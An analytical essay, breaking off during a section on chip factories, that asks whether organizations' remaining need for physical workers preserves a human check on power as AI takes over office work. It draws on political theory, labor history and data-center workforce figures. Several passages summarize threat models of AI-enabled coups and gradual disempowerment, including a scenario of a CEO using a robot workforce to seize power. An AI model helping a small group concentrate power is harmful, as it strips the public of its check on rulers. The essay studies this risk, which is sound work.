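# Physical Labor as a Remaining Human Check on Organizations That Use AI

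## The argument that organizations will still need human hands

Governments, armies and companies act through people, who draft orders, pass them on, and carry them out by driving trucks, welding pipes or guarding doors. Any of these people can refuse, and because an organization needs them, it can do only what enough of them will go along with. This limit is the human check. Refusing means withholding work that one has been ordered or paid to do, whether alone or together, openly or by working slowly.

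Artificial intelligence (AI) weakens this check where it replaces workers, because an organization doesn't have to persuade clerks, analysts and planners it no longer employs. One reply is that software can't do physical work. Even an organization that left its office work to AI would need people to build, move and maintain things and to enforce rules. Until robots can do those jobs, the people who do them keep some power to refuse.

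### Rulers and the people they depend on

The reasoning behind this reply is much older than AI. In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, which he wrote as a student around 1550 and which was published only after his death, the French writer Étienne de la Boétie asked why nations put up with a tyrant who has "no other power than the power they give him". He observed that a tyrant has two eyes and two hands like anyone else, and that the people he rules supply the rest. He concluded that they do not have to attack the tyrant, only stop supporting him.

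The Scottish philosopher David Hume started from a similar puzzle in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). Force is always on the side of the governed, he wrote, so governors "have nothing to support them but opinion". By opinion he meant people's beliefs that a government serves the general advantage and about who has a right to power and to property. His example is narrower than de la Boétie's claim. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his ordinary subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". On this account, a despot with loyal guards may be able to force everyone else to work, and he has most reason to fear refusal by armed men.

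Hume also explained why fear could not be the original foundation of a government. A ruler is a single man, and "his bodily force can reach but a small way", so any power beyond that depends on what other people believe. This was a safe assumption in 1741, but it would not hold for a person who commanded a large force of robots.

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who studied nonviolent resistance, built these observations into a general theory. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, lists six sources of a ruler's power:

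- authority, or how far people accept the ruler's right to command
- human resources, the people who obey and assist
- the skills and knowledge of those people
- intangible factors such as habits of obedience or a common faith
- material resources, including money, transport and communications
- sanctions, the punishments a ruler can inflict

Rulers produce none of these alone. Even punishment requires willing police, and it restores obedience only if the people punished start cooperating again. Sharp still considered refusal difficult, because part of the population often stays loyal and will punish the rest. Refusal therefore has to be widespread, continue under repression, and have organizations behind it, because a united ruling minority can deal with isolated opponents one at a time.

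According to Sharp, how far refusal thwarts a ruler depends on how many people and institutions disobey and how much the ruler needs them. AI can reduce that need, and if the ruler has no use for people's work, a million of them can refuse and achieve very little.

In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, the Australian social scientist Brian Martin (1989) objected that Sharp's theory makes consent too much a matter of individual will. If factory employees left to set up production elsewhere, he noted, the police would evict them from any private site they occupied, and the company would have little trouble hiring replacements. Wages, special favours, and divisions of status and ethnicity also keep people cooperating. Technology matters too, because a community that can feed and shelter itself can resist more easily than one that depends on outside suppliers. Martin still thought Sharp's theory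 was more useful to activists than the structural theories he contrasted it with.

His factory example shows the main gap in any argument from labor, which is that an employer may need welders without needing any particular welder. The argument depends on leverage, meaning how much a group's refusal to work harms an organization, given how hard the group is to replace. Leverage varies by trade and period, as it did between coal miners and oil workers, and a group can do indispensable work while having very little of it.

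### What changes when AI does the office work

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research institute Forethought, applies the cooperation theory to AI. The report examines how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a state. It starts from a premise close to Sharp's, that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this reliance spreads power through society.

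Forethought worries about leaders replacing employees with AI. When a head of state issues a directive today, employees have discretion over how to carry it out, and they can refuse it or alert the public. If the leader replaces them with AI systems trained to follow the leader's instructions, those safeguards disappear, along with the reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders that the report calls "a crucial check on power". Replacement also removes staffing limits. Governments leave many of their legal powers unused because they lack the people to exercise them, and cheap AI labor would let a leader use those powers in full, for instance by enforcing the law selectively against opponents. Sharp had observed that rulers need more helpers as their control becomes more detailed, but with enough capable AI, this is no longer true of office work.

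In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview about the report, Davidson adds that helpers constrain a leader even when none of them refuses. Someone who wants to dismantle a democracy from inside must give supporters a justification they can rally behind, which normally rules out the most brazen moves. He also cites a military government in Ghana that gave up power amid broad discontent because the country could not run well without the cooperation of the rest of society. He suggests that sufficiently powerful AI might let such a government replace the people who would not cooperate.

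The same loss could happen without anyone plotting it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which people keep institutions responsive to them. People do this deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. They also do it without trying, because states and economies need their labor and thought and therefore have reason to educate them and avoid provoking them too far. This second kind of pressure is hard to notice because every society has always had it.

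Competition weakens the check that human workers place on organizations. Firms that insist on human staff lose ground to firms that do not, and states face similar pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI administrators, if their owners can control them, do not build their own power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction, which makes them attractive to governments that value control. Unions lose leverage once an employer can replace workers with AI. The nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and can neglect its citizens because it does not need their taxes.

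AI systems need not be perfectly obedient, however. Forethought expects considerable pressure to make them follow the law and ethical norms as well as their leaders' instructions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. One passage, discussed in the law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. A civil service made up of such systems would still be somewhat reluctant to carry out requests of this kind.

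But that reluctance would come from training, and whoever controls the training could remove it. Forethought is concerned that leaders will press for systems loyal to themselves, and that they will meet less resistance in a war or an emergency. Human refusal does not depend on the developer's choices in this way, which is a reason to care how much human labor an organization still needs, even if its AI systems start out with good rules.

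### The argument in four premises

Kulveit and colleagues write mainly about machines taking over human thinking. Forethought also assumes that AI can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers completely. Under that assumption, organizations no longer need human hands, so the need for them offers no protection. The physical-labor argument therefore applies to the time before enough of these robots exist, when AI does most of the planning but machines do only part of the physical work. One of Forethought's scenarios includes such a period. A company's AI automates cognitive tasks first and physical tasks afterwards, and the company's chief executive uses the resulting robot workforce to seize power. The period could be short, because the scenario packs years of invention into months.

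For any particular action that an organization might attempt during that time, the argument runs:

1. The action needs physical work.
2. Machines cannot yet do that work.
3. Enough of the people who could do it would refuse.
4. The organization cannot replace the people who refuse in time.

If all four are true, the organization cannot carry out the action, or at least not when it wants to. The first two establish that there is a residual human task, a step in a mostly automated process that still needs a person, but they leave open whether anyone will refuse to do it. The organization's need for a person becomes leverage only if the other two are also true.

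The check fails if any one of the premises is false.

Some actions need hardly any new physical work. Forethought argues that loyal AI deployed in government could increase surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents without any military robots. Technicians still have to power and repair the computers, but their job is the same whatever the software is used for, so they may never get an order that seems worth refusing.

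In other cases machines can already do the work, or soon will. Davidson said in the AXRP interview that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to stage a coup. One reason he gave is that weapons need soldiers, whom the military trains and who are committed to the rule of law. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers. Industrial robots, usually fixed arms that do set tasks in factories, are a mature product, while humanoid robots, which have roughly human bodies, are less mature and have to cope with places built for people. An organization that uses teleoperation, the control of a robot by a person at a distance, still needs a human, but not necessarily one who lives nearby.

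People may also be willing to carry out an order because they agree with it, need the money, or fear punishment. Or they may not know what they are contributing to. This could become more common with AI-directed labor, in which people do physical work on instructions from an AI system, if each worker sees only a small piece of the job.

Finally, there may be enough substitutes for the people who refuse, as at Martin's factory. An organization can also prepare for refusal by keeping a loyal workforce of people it has selected, paid or bound to carry out orders that most others would refuse.

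An argument with this many conditions is easy to overrate. If, purely for illustration, each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true given that the ones before it are, the chance that all four are true is only about 41 percent. However, most large projects have many steps, and the four premises need to hold together at only one indispensable step for the whole project to stall. A factory that has automated everything except the repair of its own machines will still stop without repairers. To get around a refusal, the organization has to redesign the project so that it no longer needs the step, which is easier if it sees the refusal coming.

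### What is constrained, by how many people, and for how long

Claims that workers will or will not keep their power tend to run together three questions that can have different answers.

The need for human labor constrains some actions more than others. Building up a military force has always been slow and visible, as Forethought notes, because it takes many people a long time, and any of them can refuse to take part or tell others about it. Changing who gets prosecuted takes far fewer people. The need for labor could therefore make it much harder to raise a private army while barely hindering a purge of the courts.

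Another question is how many willing people are enough. De la Boétie did not think a ruler needs nearly everybody, though the cooperation theory can give that impression. He described five or six men close to the tyrant, six hundred who profit under them, and six thousand below those, who govern provinces and manage finances. In his account, favours passed down this chain tie millions to the tyrant, who uses some of his subjects to control the others.

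AI would change this pyramid, because much of what the six thousand do is administration, the kind of work AI can take over. The people who remain necessary are closer to his farm workers and artisans. They get the least out of the regime and have less reason to protect it than a well-rewarded official does, so they might be readier to refuse. But Hume's despot could drive such subjects by force as long as his guards obeyed, so the check depends heavily on whether soldiers and police refuse. Only a small share of them may need to comply. Davidson suggests in the AXRP interview that a tenth of a military might be enough for a coup if the rest do nothing because they are unsure what the others think.

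The need for human labor can last at most until AI becomes self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and machines could maintain and expand themselves without it. Forecasts of when robots might make that possible vary widely. Workers could lose their leverage well before then. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate one possible path with a simplified economic model in which wages rise at first as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Wages differ from the power to refuse, but both depend on how hard people are to replace, so the human check might also grow stronger for a while and then fail while many people are still working.

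## How a need for labor becomes a power to refuse

An organization can depend completely on some kind of work and still have little to fear from the people who do it. Suppose a government cannot run its power stations without technicians. The technicians can use that dependence to stop a policy they object to only if they know that their work supports the policy. They also have to be able to stop working, which is hard for someone who is under guard, in debt or at risk of deportation. Enough of them have to stop together, since colleagues can cover for one or two who stay home. And the government must be unable to replace them before the stoppage does serious damage.

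The last condition is mostly about time. A government has stocks of fuel and spare parts, strikers have savings, and replacements take from a day to several years to find and train. A strike does serious damage only if the stocks run out before the strikers' savings do and before the replacements are ready. A government with enough coal could therefore outlast a strike by power plant technicians, even if replacing them would take more than a year.

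### What a sector loses without people

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, proposed measuring an economic sector's need for people by asking how far its output would fall if nobody could do any of the work people now do in it. In every major sector, she notes, the answer has always been 100 percent. A modern farm has far more machinery than a medieval one, but without people its tractors and harvesters would stand idle.

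Cotra thinks farm yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent if the machines were removed and people had to farm like medieval peasants. This loss and the loss from removing people add up to nearly 200 percent, which is possible because people and machines are complements, each worth much less without the other. The fact that machines do most of the digging and cutting therefore doesn't show that people hardly matter to farming.

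Cotra describes three stages in which removing people from a sector does progressively less damage. At adequacy, machines can for the first time produce something in the sector with no people at all, though output would still collapse. At parity, losing the machines would slow the sector more than losing all the people would. People may still be much better at some important tasks, so losing them would still slow the sector. At supremacy, output would rise if people left. Chess has already reached this stage, because a human playing alongside a computer can do no better than defer to it on every move.

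Until a sector reaches adequacy, a refusal by everyone who could do the work would halt it. After that, an organization could withstand even a total refusal if it could accept lower output, and at supremacy the refusal would not reduce its output at all. Cotra had earlier defined the full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading AI company could fire its entire technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25 percent. She places this somewhat beyond parity. If that staff went on strike, the company could continue indefinitely at the slower pace.

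This measure overstates the leverage of real strikers, because it involves removing everyone who could do the job, including the people an employer might hire instead. It is also hard to tell when a sector has become adequate because, as Cotra points out, nobody would bother to hand work over to machines that could barely do it. An organization might not find out that it can survive without its workers until they walk out.

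### Why a small share of the work can be enough

People who do very little of the work in a process can still stop it. If a hundred people do the same job, losing one reduces output by about 1 percent. But if a product has to pass through a hundred steps in turn, and machines do 99 of them, losing the person at the remaining step stops all output. Automation can even increase the output lost when one person refuses. When a thousand workers make a thousand units a day, each accounts for one unit. If new machines let ten workers make ten thousand, each accounts for a thousand. However, ten people are also much easier to watch, pay off or choose for their loyalty.

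Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, discuss how common such steps are likely to be. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, expects that robots will be able to do 99 percent of many tasks and will need a person on site for the rest. If an economy needs a resource from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. He also observes that factories often find it cheaper to use a simple robot that does 90 percent of a task and have a person carry the box of parts to it than to buy a robot that can walk.

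The person who carries parts in a factory can stop the line by going home, but has almost no leverage because the factory can find a replacement the same afternoon. Lee contrasts this with the semiconductor industry. He thinks that if all its employees vanished and left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Their work is no more indispensable than the parts carrier's, but they would have enormous leverage if they acted together because they are so hard to replace.

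This kind of leverage gives employers a reason to get rid of it. Cotra replied to Lee that companies would train AI systems on the specialists' unwritten knowledge because it is so valuable.

The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguished structural power, which workers have because of their place in the economy, from associational power, which they get by organizing in unions and parties. Beverly Silver's history *Forces of Labor* divides structural power into two kinds. Workers have marketplace bargaining power if their skills are scarce, unemployment is low, or they can live for a while without wages. They have workplace bargaining power if a stoppage at their point in production spreads far beyond it, as it often does with dockworkers. The historian John Womack took the idea of workplace power further and urged labor organizers to begin by working out which jobs the other jobs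 technically depend on.

In these terms, the parts carrier has workplace bargaining power but no marketplace bargaining power. The physical-labor argument usually shows only that people will keep workplace bargaining power.

### Coal miners and oil workers

In *Carbon democracy* (2009), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell explained a large part of political history by workers' position in the energy supply. By the end of the nineteenth century, industrial countries drew most of their energy from a few coalfields and moved it along railways and canals and through ports. This placed large numbers of workers at the junctions of a few routes. Mitchell argued that their power came partly from their unions, ideas and alliances, and partly from their ability to slow or cut off the energy that factories, offices and homes relied on.

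Miners were also unusually free to act. They worked in pairs in separate underground chambers, generally decided for themselves where to cut, and rarely saw a supervisor. Between 1881 and 1905, miners in the United States struck about three times as often as the average worker in major industries. Their strikes tended to spread to railways, docks and shipping. After a wave of coal strikes in 1889, Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany dropped Bismarck's hard-line social policy and backed labor reforms. Mitchell thinks the threat to energy supplies helped push industrialists and their political allies to accept universal suffrage and the welfare state, which they hoped would calm workers.

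Oil gave workers fewer such chances, on his account. Underground pressure brings it to the surface, so producing a given amount of energy takes fewer people, and they work above ground where managers can see them. Pumps and pipelines replaced coal trains. Coal tended to travel along a branching network with a single main trunk, while oil could take several routes, and a tanker could change destination at sea. If a strike closed one oilfield, companies could ship from another. From the 1920s on, producers exported 60 to 80 percent of the world's oil, while the share for coal settled at around 15 percent.

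After the Second World War, American planners set out to move western Europe from coal to oil, and they justified spending scarce steel and Marshall Plan aid on the change partly by the need to weaken the coal miners. Individual miners had been very hard to replace, so their opponents replaced the fuel instead, which took years and could not have ended any particular strike.

Mitchell also recounts how employers and governments beat oil strikes directly. During the Arab revolt of 1936 in Palestine, strikers tried to shut down the port, the railway and the refinery at Haifa. The British defeated them by using naval engineers to run the trains and Jewish workers to staff the port and refinery. In Iraq in 1948, oil workers closed a crucial pumping station for two weeks, until the company surrounded them with machine guns and armored cars and cut off their food.

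These cases raise a difficulty for the theory, because force and replacement workers beat the strikers, and either can be used against coal miners too. The geographer Mazen Labban, in *Book Review*, makes a related criticism of Mitchell's longer 2011 book. Oil-producing governments cut off supplies for political ends in the 1970s, so the network could be interrupted, and Labban asks why workers in particular could not do it. He thinks politics explains this more than pipes and tankers do. He also accuses Mitchell of choosing oil strikes selectively and of leaving out the newspapers, parties and shared beliefs that turned scattered strikes into a movement.

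The strongest counterexample is the Iranian revolution. In *Linkages of oil and politics* (2019), the historian Peyman Jafari argues that the scale of the oil strikes of 1978 and 1979 calls into question Mitchell's generalization about the physical properties of oil. Jafari's longer narrative, *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*, reports that the oil industry employed roughly 80,000 of Iran's 3.54 million workers (2.3 percent), or 160,000 (4.5 percent) with subcontractors. Their strikes deprived the state of export revenue and left the army and the ministries short of fuel. By early January 1979, Iran was producing just over a quarter of the fuel it normally needed in winter.

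Repression did not restart production. At Gachsaran and Aghajari, soldiers forced people to work at bayonet point, but the workers struck anyway in mid-December. When officials threatened to dismiss strikers, more than 6,000 quit, and the government had no second oil workforce to call on.

It is unclear how much the strikes achieved by themselves. Mass demonstrations had been going on for months before the first strike, and the strikers' own union said the depots held a year's supply of fuel, which the government was withholding to turn people against the strikers. Jafari still makes a good case that the strikes were decisive, and they show that a few people in the right position can damage even a state that depends on oil.

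What happened next supports Labban's point about organization. The oil workers had elected strike committees at individual workplaces but had no national body to represent them all. At the end of December, Ayatollah Khomeini appointed a committee to coordinate the strikes. It persuaded workers to resume production for domestic use, and by late January it was overseeing almost the entire industry. Other people decided what would replace the state that the workers had brought to a halt.

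In Iran's most recent wave of unrest, by contrast, oil workers did not stage large strikes. *Why Iran's Oil Workers Have Not Struck*, a commentary from the Middle East Forum, a think tank, attributes this to tight security, the workers' insulation from the country's economic troubles, and above all Iran's division of its oil workforce into two tiers over three decades. Oil's physical properties have not changed since 1978, and the state still relies on oil income. If the commentary is right, the government removed much of the danger of a strike by changing the terms of employment, even though it needs the workers as much as before.

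### Rulers who need workers and give them no say

The history of forced labor is a more serious problem for the idea that being needed protects people. Slave plantations could not have run without slaves, but this did not give the slaves a veto. Owners held them by force because the plantations depended on their labor.

In *Carbon Technocracy*, the historian Victor Seow studies Fushun, a coal mine in northeast China that became the largest in East Asia under Japanese management. Maggie Clinton's review of the book describes how managers fingerprinted and drug-tested Chinese miners, policed them harshly, and gave them lower pay and worse housing than Japanese workers. The managers also raised wages and shortened hours to increase output, and hoped to replace as much labor as they could with machines. Together these methods prevented the kind of worker power that Mitchell found in Europe. Another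 review describes electric fences, watchtowers and, during the war, forced labor. According to the Weatherhead East Asian Institute's *WEAI Author Q&A* with Seow, the mine continued to rely heavily on the workers its operators had expected machines to replace.

Economists have tried to work out when employers will use force in this way. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model one employer and one worker. The main quantities are:

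- *g*, the amount of coercion, which they call "guns" and which also stands for guards, confiscated identity papers and friendly courts
- *η*, how costly coercion is, which depends on laws, institutions and technology
- *ū*, the worker's outside option, or how well off she would be elsewhere
- *a*, her effort, which is also the probability that the work succeeds
- *x* and *P*, the output if the work succeeds and the price it sells for

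The employer chooses *g* and offers a wage for success and a punishment for failure. A worker who rejects the offer gets *ū − g*, because the employer harms her before she escapes. If she accepts, she decides how hard to work.

Since coercion makes leaving worse, each extra unit of it lets the employer lower the wage for success by one unit. The employer pays that wage only when the work succeeds, which happens with probability *a*, so an extra unit of coercion saves *a* on average. The total cost of coercion is *η* times a function *χ(g)* that rises more and more steeply, and the employer adds coercion until the next unit would cost as much as it saves:

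*ηχ′(g) = a*

Here *χ′(g)* is the slope of the cost function. For example, if *χ(g)* is *g*²/2 and *η* is 1, then *g* equals *a*. An employer who wants to raise the work's chance of success from 50 to 80 percent will therefore raise coercion from 0.5 to 0.8.

Workers therefore suffer more coercion when their work becomes more valuable. A rise in *P* or *x* makes the employer want more effort, and more effort makes coercion more worthwhile. A better outside option reduces coercion. Workers with good alternatives are expensive to motivate, so the employer settles for less effort and has less use for guns. The worker's final position is *ū − g*, so a better alternative helps her both directly and by reducing coercion.

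A shortage of workers therefore pushes in two directions. With fewer workers, there is less output, its price rises, and coercion becomes more profitable. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this the labor demand effect. But a shortage also raises wages in the part of the economy where people work freely. This improves the alternative to coerced work and so reduces coercion, which is the outside option effect. They write the outside option as:

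*ū = ũ(L) − [γ/(1 − γ)]G*

*L* is the amount of labor, *ũ(L)* is the wage in free employment, *G* is the average level of coercion, and *γ* is the chance that a worker who escapes ends up with another coercive employer. Where most employers use force, a worker gains little by running away from one of them. A shortage of workers increases coercion if it raises the price of output by more than it raises workers' outside options.

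Acemoglu and Wolitzky developed the model partly to settle a historical dispute, which *Contagious Coercion* (2023), a study of Baltic serfdom, also describes. The economist Evsey Domar blamed the spread of serfdom in eastern Europe on population loss after the Black Death. The historian Robert Brenner objected that western Europe lost a similar share of its people, yet serfdom declined there. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western peasants could escape to cities. In the east, towns were few and weak, and western demand for grain kept the price of farm output high. This explanation is plausible, but their paper does not test it against data.

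There is better evidence that employers understand the value of closing off workers' alternatives. *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, by Dippel, Greif and Trefler, covers 14 sugar-growing islands in the British West Indies from emancipation in 1838 until 1913. Former slaves could live by farming small plots, and planters lobbied governments to evict and jail those who did so without title to the land. In Britain itself, free workers who broke an employment contract committed a criminal offense until 1875, according to INET's *Between Free and Forced Labor*.

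The model contains one worker at a time, who accepts or rejects an offer, so it cannot show whether coerced workers would refuse together. It does show that an employer's need for labor gives workers a better deal only when they have somewhere else to go.

The model also suggests which of the remaining human tasks people could most easily be forced to do. In an extension of the model, workers who expect coercion avoid learning skills that are useful only to their current employer, because being more productive there would bring more coercion. They even have a reason to damage the employer's equipment. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use this to explain why forced labor has been common in work that takes effort and little skill, and rare in work that takes care. An organization could use force fairly effectively if it needed people only to carry and load, but it would have more trouble if it needed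 them to maintain delicate machines, because it could not easily tell a careless repair from an honest mistake.

Migrant workers without secure rights fall between free and forced labor. They can usually quit, but those whose permission to stay in the country depends on their employer may lose that permission and their home along with the job. When oil workers in Saudi Arabia held a general strike in 1956, Mitchell reports, the American-owned oil company identified the leaders to the government, which imprisoned or deported them. Such workers can also find it hard to act together if employers pay and house them by nationality. They can still do so, as in Bahrain in 1938, when Bahrainis, other Arabs and Indians took part in strikes together, according to the introduction to *Unruly Labor*.

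### When the people harmed are not the people needed

Refusal is also of little use to people whose work the ruler does not want. The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung made this point in a 1989 book on nonviolence in Israel and Palestine. If a government would be happy to see a group leave, the group cannot put pressure on it by staying home. Ralph Summy, another scholar of nonviolence, similarly argued in a 1994 essay on extremely ruthless opponents that a ruler's cruelty matters less than whether the ruler depends on the people who resist.

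Galtung's answer was to look for intermediaries. The people harmed may be able to persuade others closer to the government, who may in turn persuade people the government depends on. He called this a great chain of nonviolence. The chain can break wherever people dislike or fear the group that needs their help, or know nobody in it.

AI would make such chains more important, because it can reduce the number of people a government needs without reducing the number it can harm. Kulveit and colleagues, *Intelligence Curse*, and *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) all compare governments that need few people to states that live on natural resources and neglect their citizens. If a government still needed only a few thousand technicians and mechanics, everyone else would have to hope that those workers would refuse on others' behalf.

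Workers whom a government depends on sometimes use that position to make political demands. In late October 1978, Iran's oil workers demanded an end to martial law, the release of all political prisoners and the abolition of the secret police, along with changes in their own industry. They had grievances as employees, but Jafari shows that they also had strong ties to nearby working-class communities and shared the wider anger at repression. A government that kept its last essential workers well paid and apart from everyone else would weaken such ties.

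### Displaced office workers as replacements

Office workers who lose their jobs to AI will need other work, and much of what remains will be physical. An organization would then have more people available to replace workers who refuse.

The Industrial Revolution offers a rough precedent. Irwin and colleagues note that when power looms displaced hand weavers in Britain, productivity rose, but wages stagnated and conditions worsened because workers had too little bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Displaced workers eventually found jobs in the mechanized factories. Mill owners in those decades could choose from many people who had recently lost their livelihoods. The comparison is imperfect because the weavers already had experience with cloth, while an accountant who turned to welding would be starting without any experience in the trade.

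In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an increase in available workers, like a shortage, normally has two opposing effects. It lowers the price of output, which makes coercion less profitable, and it worsens workers' alternatives, which makes coercion more likely. AI could remove the first effect. If cheap planning and design make building and repair the main bottleneck, physical work will become more valuable while the loss of office jobs leaves people with fewer alternatives. Both changes would make coercion more likely. This is an extrapolation from a model of farms and mines, and it would fail if demand for physical labor grew fast enough to absorb everyone who had lost an office job, because workers could then leave a bad employer for a better one.

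Whether displaced people would agree to replace strikers depends partly on solidarity. In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) model the split between people whom AI is already displacing and those it will displace later. In their model, a movement fights a series of battles against an opponent, and each side can be divided into parts. When the opponent is twice as strong as the movement and has ten parts, their formula gives a united movement an 80 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent for a movement in five parts and about 0.1 percent for one in ten parts.

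Uniting requires a sacrifice now and brings a benefit later, if at all, so people do not do it automatically. In the model, each member agrees to unite only if the improvement in the chance of winning, multiplied by the value of winning over all future years, is greater than the sacrifice. People who think their own jobs are safe, believe the cause is hopeless or care little about the future will stay out. The numbers come from an abstract contest, and Park and Tegmark's historical examples illustrate the model more than they test it, but the conditions for joining are reasonable. If electricians did nothing for displaced clerks because robots seemed a long way off, they could hardly count on those clerks to refuse the electricians' jobs during a strike.

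The pool of replacements will grow unevenly across trades. A former clerk can start at once as a parts carrier, a warehouse hand or a guard, so people in those jobs would lose leverage first. Training an electrician or a specialist in chip-making machinery takes years, so unemployed analysts could not replace electricians who walked out tomorrow. Some employers have trained people in reserve, as the United States government did when it used supervisors and military staff to replace striking air traffic controllers in 1981. An employer without such a reserve would have to start training displaced office workers well before giving an order that its electricians might refuse.

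## Building, maintaining and transporting

An organization needs people to build and maintain its data centers and to deliver the equipment, but a refusal does harm much sooner in some cases than in others. An electrician who refuses to wire a new data center delays its opening. If the electrician refuses to maintain one that is already running, nobody may notice for weeks. A driver who won't deliver new servers delays them until the company finds another driver, which could take an afternoon.

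The AI industry, for example, depends on many kinds of physical work. Miners dig up quartz and metals, chip factories turn silicon into processors, and construction crews build the data centers and power plants those processors need. In a post on self-sufficient AI, Cotra writes that to keep running without people, machines would have to keep repairing the power supply and the buildings. To multiply, they would also have to mine quartz, make wafers and chips, and build more data centers and power plants.

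The same division applies to an organization that still employs people. If its builders refuse to work, it stops growing but keeps what it has. It starts to lose what it has if its maintenance workers refuse, and how quickly depends on the equipment.

### Building data centers and power plants

Building a data center takes far more people than running one. Industry representatives told JLARC, the audit commission of Virginia's legislature, that about 1,500 people work on a typical building at the height of construction, which takes 12 to 18 months, and that about 50 work there afterwards. If the crew averaged half its peak size over 15 months, it would put in about 940 person-years, as much as the permanent staff would do in almost 19 years. The business news site Quartz (2026) collected figures for some larger projects, and the gap is similar:

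| Project | Construction workers | Permanent workers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical 250,000-square-foot building in Virginia (JLARC) | about 1,500 at peak | about 50 |
| Abilene, Texas (Quartz) | 4,000 at peak | 57 by contract, probably 100 or more |
| Meta, Louisiana (Quartz) | about 5,000 | about 500 |
| Microsoft, La Porte, Indiana (Quartz) | 2,000 | up to 600 |

Labor for a whole industry is easier to count per unit of power. *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, assumes about 5 person-years of work for each megawatt of data center, 6 for each megawatt of generating capacity and 0.05 for transmission. At those rates, a one-gigawatt data center with an equally large new power supply would need about 11,000 person-years, slightly more than half of it for the power supply.

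The industry worries most about electricians. CSIS estimates that they work roughly 1,800 hours per megawatt, so a one-gigawatt data center would occupy 900 of them for a year. Their work is less than a fifth of the labor. The electricians' union says that electrical work makes up 45 to 70 percent of construction costs, according to Fortune (2026), but those costs include a lot of expensive equipment. Their share of the labor is the better guide to how many people could refuse, though the building is useless without them.

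There is good evidence that electricians are scarce, but the most widely quoted number, 349,000, doesn't show it. *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds* (2026), from the trade association Associated Builders and Contractors, estimates how many new workers American construction would need that year. The estimate covers all construction, from houses to highways, and most of the need comes from retirements. It was also the association's lowest since 2021, according to ENR's *Construction’s Labor ‘Relief’ Masks Structural Risk as Demand Cools* (2026).

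Scotty Wristen, a master electrician in Abilene, said in November 2026 that data centers paid at least three times what he could offer and that one local company had lost 42 workers in a day. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026), which relays his account from CNBC, notes that only his word supports the pay comparison. But a homebuilder in the same city told The Texas Tribune (2026) that houses took two months longer to finish than before the data centers came.

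The power sector is competing for many of the same people. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2025 that the United States would need 207,000 more transmission and distribution workers by 2030, or 386,000 counting replacements for retirees. *Data Center Rush Worsens Shortages of Power, Grid Workers* (Rochas, 2026) reports that the bank's analysts expected another 300,000 jobs in manufacturing, building and operating new power capacity. CSIS's estimate is much lower, at 63,000 to 140,000 additional skilled workers by 2030, because it counts only the extra demand that AI creates.

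In Silver's terms, electricians now have marketplace bargaining power as well as workplace bargaining power. Training more of them is slow, and money only partly fixes that. An apprenticeship takes four or five years, and CSIS considers the shortage of instructors the biggest constraint. An electrician with data center experience can earn $80,000 to $120,000 a year in the field, while a teaching job often pays $50,000 to $70,000.

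So far, electricians have used this power to get better pay, and the shortage has drawn them toward data centers. If a few dozen walked out on principle, an employer who can pay triple could replace them by hiring electricians away from homebuilders. Replacements would be hard to find only if most of the trade refused the work. CSIS also recommends immigration as a short-term remedy for the shortage, and some immigrant workers might need their employer's backing to stay in the country.

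High turnover makes a collective refusal harder to organize. Quartz cites research on western boomtowns where annual turnover in the construction workforce was 100 to 200 percent, so the average job changed hands once or twice a year. About 60 percent of the workers came from elsewhere. Contractors who regularly lose workers at that rate already have a system for replacing them, and workers who have known each other for a few months are unlikely to have a strike fund.

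A successful refusal would still be expensive. Labor is a small part of a data center's cost, but CSIS estimates that one left idle for lack of electricians could tie up hundreds of millions of dollars. Part of the loss is permanent, because computers go out of date. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found in *Global Data Center Survey 2026* that operators replace servers after about 41 months, so a six-month delay in installing servers already bought wastes about a seventh of their useful life.

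Machines cannot yet replace the people who build data centers. Cranes and excavators do the heavy lifting, but people operate them. Making parts of a data center in a factory mainly moves work from the site to the factory, though this could still help an employer if factory workers were less likely to refuse the work than builders on site.

### Chips and the materials for them

Chip factories are already among the most automated workplaces in the world. People seldom touch the wafers, which move between machines in carriers on overhead tracks. Yet Taiwan's TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips for AI, employs more than 80,000 people.

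In their debate over self-sufficiency, Cotra and Lee discuss why factories still employ people. Lee suspects that the factories automated most of their routine tasks long ago and keep staff because machines break, and someone with very specific knowledge of the machine has to be there when that happens, including on the night shift. He also wonders whether replacing those people would make a factory run much faster. If it wouldn't, the company would save only their salaries.

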